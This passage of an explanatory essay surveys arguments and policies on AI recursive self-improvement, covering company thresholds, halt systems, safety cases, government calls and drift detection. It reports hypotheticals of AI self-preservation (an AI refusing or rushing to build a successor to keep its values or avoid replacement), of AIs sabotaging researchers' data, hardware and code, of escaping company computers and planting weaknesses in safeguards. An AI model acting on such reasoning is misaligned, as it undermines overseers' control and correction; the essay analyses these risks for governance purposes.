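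Lambert's argument offers limited reassurance about safety. If models improve at a constant rate while their safety slowly declines, people have more time to notice the decline, but they could still miss it by checking the wrong things. He also expects socially destabilising changes within a few years.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

Other sceptics think AI may improve quickly but will take longer to change the world. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes this view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls AI transformative but argues that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI changes.

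Medicine is one of their examples. AI may discover promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They add that society could also look for ways to make trials faster. Anthropic similarly says, in a passage Conitzer quotes, that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

In September, Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart showing AI completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. He argued that automating tasks isn't the same as automating the whole process, and that even an automated process needn't lead to an intelligence explosion. Once people understand a job well enough to describe it as a task, they can give it to AI, but they still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. He also pointed to software companies where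 AI writes almost all the code. These companies release products somewhat faster, but they still need people, and it isn't clear that their users are much better off.

Narayanan predicts slow change, and he welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people many chances to check what AI is doing. But he concedes that "full RSI", with no people in the process, could end human control of AI.

Slow institutions protect against some dangers better than others. A new drug can't reach patients without a clinical trial, but an AI that escaped from a company's computers wouldn't need anyone's permission. A company can also automate its own research much faster than hospitals or courts change. Kapoor and colleagues recommend several defences besides alignment. They call resilience the most neglected, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Resilience can help even if nobody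 has found the fault that caused the harm. A hospital that can work without its computers for a day is safer whether they fail because of a bug, an attack or an AI with the wrong goals.

### Salvaggio on the "self"

The writer Eryk Salvaggio doubts that current systems can improve themselves without outside direction. He asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, since a company has many copies of a model working on separate tasks rather than one AI that contemplates and rebuilds itself. On each task, some automatic signal stands in for human judgement, and how well the copies improve depends on the quality of those signals.

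The signals are best when a computer can check the answer. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on such problems. Salvaggio accepts that this training produces real abilities but denies that it will also make models better at choosing research questions or abandoning bad ideas. He cites the two AI-written papers that human experts rejected.

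He compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes "a wall of horrid sound". Because the agents all come from the same training, he expects them to converge on the same ideas unless something adds variety. He comes closer than Lambert to predicting a breakdown, although the failure would be repetition rather than accumulating bugs.

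The comparison also shows how to avoid the problem. A microphone howls only if each trip round the loop makes the sound louder, and turning down the volume stops it. In the same way, faults in the earlier model escalated only if they caused new faults faster than the system removed them. Most self-improving systems also take in new information. When an agent runs a program that crashes, the crash gives it information that wasn't in its training. The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept a varied archive of agents and did much better with it than without it. Salvaggio's objection therefore applies best to open-ended research, where nothing like a crash reveals a bad idea.

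### Would a capable AI refuse?

Salib gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. Bostrom's argument implies that people should be afraid to build an AI more capable than themselves, and Salib thinks it gives an AI the same reason not to build a more capable successor. He adds that words like "fear" can be metaphors here, since the argument requires only that the AI act as if it had goals.

He imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips. It always made them by bending metal, and came to value the bending itself. It now trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting metal in moulds is more efficient, and comes to value casting instead. The successor is an improvement by the standard of the original reward, but to the first AI it is a dangerous rival for the world's metal. The first AI can copy the reward exactly, but it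 can't copy its own values, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. If it learns to align successors before it recognises the risk, it never has a reason to stop. Salib thinks it will recognise the risk first, learn to improve itself second, and solve alignment last. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human level, at least if the decision is left to the AIs.

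An AI might avoid the problem by making changes that don't affect its goals, such as running on faster chips or making copies of itself and deleting them after each job. Salib replies that copies could become competitors if each one values only the metal it bends itself, and that building better chips might require a factory, which people would probably notice. He also thinks a very large increase in speed might change what a system values. But these replies don't cover every case, because an AI could rewrite a slow part of its code and prove that the new version gives exactly the same answers.

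An AI might also escape the argument if its goal were a short formula rather than a tangle of learned habits, because it could more easily check whether a successor shared that goal. This would be bad for people, whose values are complicated, because an AI that cared about all of those values might hesitate to build a successor while one that cared only about paper clips went ahead. A simple goal wouldn't remove the Löbian obstacle, which makes it hard for a system to prove that a successor's reasoning is trustworthy, but an AI might act without proof.

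An AI might also risk building a successor because the alternative is worse. Suppose its developers plan to replace it next month with a model that will certainly not share its goals. It would then do better to build its own successor, even one with only a 30% chance of sharing them. Salib's argument works best for an AI that loses little by waiting.

Companies decide whether to build the next model, and today's models help when asked. Progress hasn't levelled off since 2024, but this is weak evidence against Salib's prediction. He made it only for AIs that could act on their own wishes, and he warned that people might push ahead anyway.

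He also considers whether AIs could stop them. Several capable systems might cooperate to corrupt researchers' data, damage their hardware and "add bugs to their code". Accumulating faults would then slow progress, much as the bug argument predicts. But the AIs would have introduced the faults on purpose, and people would already have lost control.

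## Thresholds, company commitments and proposed rules

People still decide how fast AI research goes, and the leading companies have published policies on when they would hold back. Each policy describes thresholds, which are levels of ability that the company considers dangerous, and what the company will do if a model reaches one.

### What counts as dangerous self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research.

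Either of two signs would show that a model is Critical. One is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a full generation of improvement, as from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks), sustained for several months.

OpenAI calls the speed test a "lagging indicator". If "several months" means three, the company would build about three new generations of models before it could be sure it had crossed the threshold. By then, an undetected fault in the first generation could be in all of them.

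The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also combine automation with speed. The table gives the thresholds from the 2025 versions of all three policies.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It helps like a strong engineering assistant for every researcher | Tighten security |
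| OpenAI, Critical | It outperforms human research scientists, or progress is five times as fast for several months | Halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| Anthropic, lower | It can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Tighten security and argue in writing that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable |
| Anthropic, higher | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one | Protect the model against theft by governments, and probably make a similar written argument |
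| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Tighten security and review the case for safety before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | It can replace any Google team working on better AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stronger security |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, separating what it promises to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

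Speed is hard to measure precisely enough for such rules. METR's figures for Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. A company that had promised to act when its speed doubled could choose a method that put it above or below that threshold.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. An online essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that a company with so much money at stake shouldn't certify itself. For GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested self-improvement. The essay also objects that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards a Critical model would need.

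The cybersecurity threshold has already caused a dispute of this kind. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked (Fortune, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that another model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework calls for a halt at that level too, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI added safeguards and released Astra. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise delay a model's release without preventing it.

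OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes how outside staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement doesn't give them the power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, but people who study alignment and monitoring directly may be more likely to find a hidden fault than people who measure speed.

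### Routine AI development or recursive self-improvement?

A company's thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do, but teams can use the same model very differently. One team might have it suggest code that people review, while another lets it rewrite its own scaffold overnight and approve the changes itself.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a project on this problem with support from the Future of Life Institute. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Looking at the configuration makes sense because, in the experiments on self-changing agents, some of the agents that became less safe ran on fairly weak models that no company threshold would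 have covered. The project's page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, says there is "no consensus" yet on what the new oversight should look like.

A more detailed scheme comes from 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu whose title means "When AI starts to build itself". It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating by ability and catastrophic risk without breaking up the self-improvement loop, and proposes five levels:

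| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed target | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limit its resources and require outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | Require a special licence and continuous audits |
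| 5 | Improves itself recursively in full | Ban unsupervised development and require joint international assessment of every experiment |

The column also proposes separating the stages of the loop so that no single system could complete it, and requiring people to approve every major change. Separation would make it harder for a fault in the improver to spread to the gate. This would work less well if both ran on similar models, which tend to miss the same faults.

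The lower levels require little checking. The shop's program would be at level 2 while it looked for a faster sorting routine, so the shop would have to isolate it and keep logs. The faulty routine would still pass the tests, and the logs would help only after someone noticed missing payments and wanted to know which version had started losing them.

### Safety cases and halt orders

In aviation and nuclear power, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something similar for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI thinks developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run of this kind before continuing it. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each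 new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

A safety case addresses the bug argument better than a speed limit does, because its authors have to explain why they trust their tests. If they relied on a test suite that the model could edit, a reviewer could object even if every test had passed. But the authors can only discuss dangers they have thought of, and if AI writes most of the case, reviewers may trust it too easily.

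*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes the company's current practice. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research. When staff start using a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely, and it adds further protection against misuse at public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

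People can also order a halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. The system also stops the models if it fails itself, as a safety device should. This is useful against an agent that is attacking another company's computers. It helps less with a silent fault, which could go unnoticed for weeks, because most of the delay comes before anyone decides to intervene.

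Monitoring also costs money. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company might accept this expense after a public scandal but come under pressure to cut it when a rival releases a better model.

### Proposals to slow down together

Anthropic wrote in June that the world would benefit from having "the *option* to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, so that alignment research and society could keep up. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company suggested a global coordination mechanism, loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic gave few details, but the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed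 down.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't believe the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to go public, but it could have a commercial motive and still be right about the danger. Its promise also requires little of the company until somebody builds the mechanism.

Many people inside the companies want such a mechanism. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement had 1,134 signatories when it appeared in July, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing development. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

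Anthropic has also tried to stop others from using Claude to speed up their own AI development. Willison (2026), a programmer, quotes Anthropic's documentation for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which describes interventions that make Claude less effective at tasks such as building infrastructure for training frontier models. Willison also highlights a complaint that users would never know when this happened. If Anthropic restricted a project by mistake, the programmers working on it could get worse help without warning, and might not check the code more carefully.

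On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't said where the first limit should be or what would count as passing the check. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, while under shared rules each company would know what the others had to do. If the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the companies would also need a way to detect violations.

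OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure of progress, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in eight, the perplexity falls to 8.

But a model can get better at tasks without getting better at predicting text, for example through reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity alone while its models became much more capable.

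A perplexity limit also wouldn't detect improvements to a scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on SWE-bench while its model, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same.

### Governments, campaigners and the law

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland's office published on September 21. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya and Singapore. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The original list didn't include the United States or China, where the leading developers are based.

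The leaders want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders don't mention self-improvement or say what the thresholds should be. Testing before release could also come too late, because a company can use a model to build its successor long before it releases either.

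Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, called these "excellent first steps" but wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) repeated UN human rights chief Volker Türk's call for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also opposed any liability shield and asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future US-China agreement.

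Such hardware might reveal a large training run, which needs thousands of processors for weeks. It would be less useful for detecting changes to scaffolds, since some of the self-improving agents in the experiments needed only a few dozen changes and a rented model. Inspectors who could read a company's records would have a better chance of finding such changes.

In November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) built on the leaders' statement. The participants, including policymakers, researchers and developers, committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

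Existing laws address self-improvement indirectly. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act mentions models "training other models" as a possible risk. California's SB 53 doesn't name self-improvement, but it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which is where self-improvement would begin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the California and EU rules, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for self-improvement.

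Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly use companies' frameworks to hold the companies accountable. This gives the frameworks some legal force, but companies still write them. If a company sets a threshold too high or leaves out a danger, a regulator who checks only whether it followed its framework won't object.

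### Which measures would catch slow faults?

OpenAI's framework wasn't designed for faults that build up slowly. The company tracks a kind of risk only if, among other things, its severe harms would be immediate or couldn't be remedied. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A small decline in honesty from one model to the next would fall far short of that, even if it continued for years.

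The framework comes closer in a category that OpenAI studies but doesn't formally track. That category covers models that undermine their safeguards, for example by planting weaknesses in safeguard code. An accidental bug in that code could do the same damage, but a test for sabotage might not find it.

| Measure | What triggers it | Would it catch slow faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement thresholds | Ability or speed | No, unless the extra checks at a threshold happen to find them |
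| Agreed limits based on perplexity | Better text prediction | No, though the safety check at each limit might |
| Halt orders | An alert or a human decision | Only after someone notices |
| Incident reports | Visible harm | Late, but they can reveal a pattern across companies |
| Safety cases | Each major training run | Yes, if they cover gradual change |
| Outside assessors | An agreed schedule or scope | Yes, if they can compare old and new versions |

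Whether a gate catches gradual worsening depends heavily on which earlier model it compares a new version with. Suppose a model misleads its users in 1% of difficult cases, and each generation raises that rate by a tenth, so the next model does it in 1.1%. Testers would need about 160,000 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual standard of statistical significance. A gate that compared each version only with the one before would almost certainly let the change through each time.

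After 24 generations the rate would be almost 10%. Testers who still had the original model could detect that difference with about 100 trials of each model. The decline would take less than two years at OpenAI's Critical speed of four weeks per generation. At a fifth of that speed it would take about nine years, and no self-improvement threshold based on speed would apply.

A rule against drift could therefore take little effort to follow. Developers would have to keep an early version that they have good reason to trust, along with the tests they used on it, and compare every new model with that version as well as with its immediate parent. They would also have to keep the models from accessing the tests, and people would need to add new tests as they discovered new kinds of fault. None of the company thresholds depends on such a comparison, and the leaders didn't ask for one in their statement.
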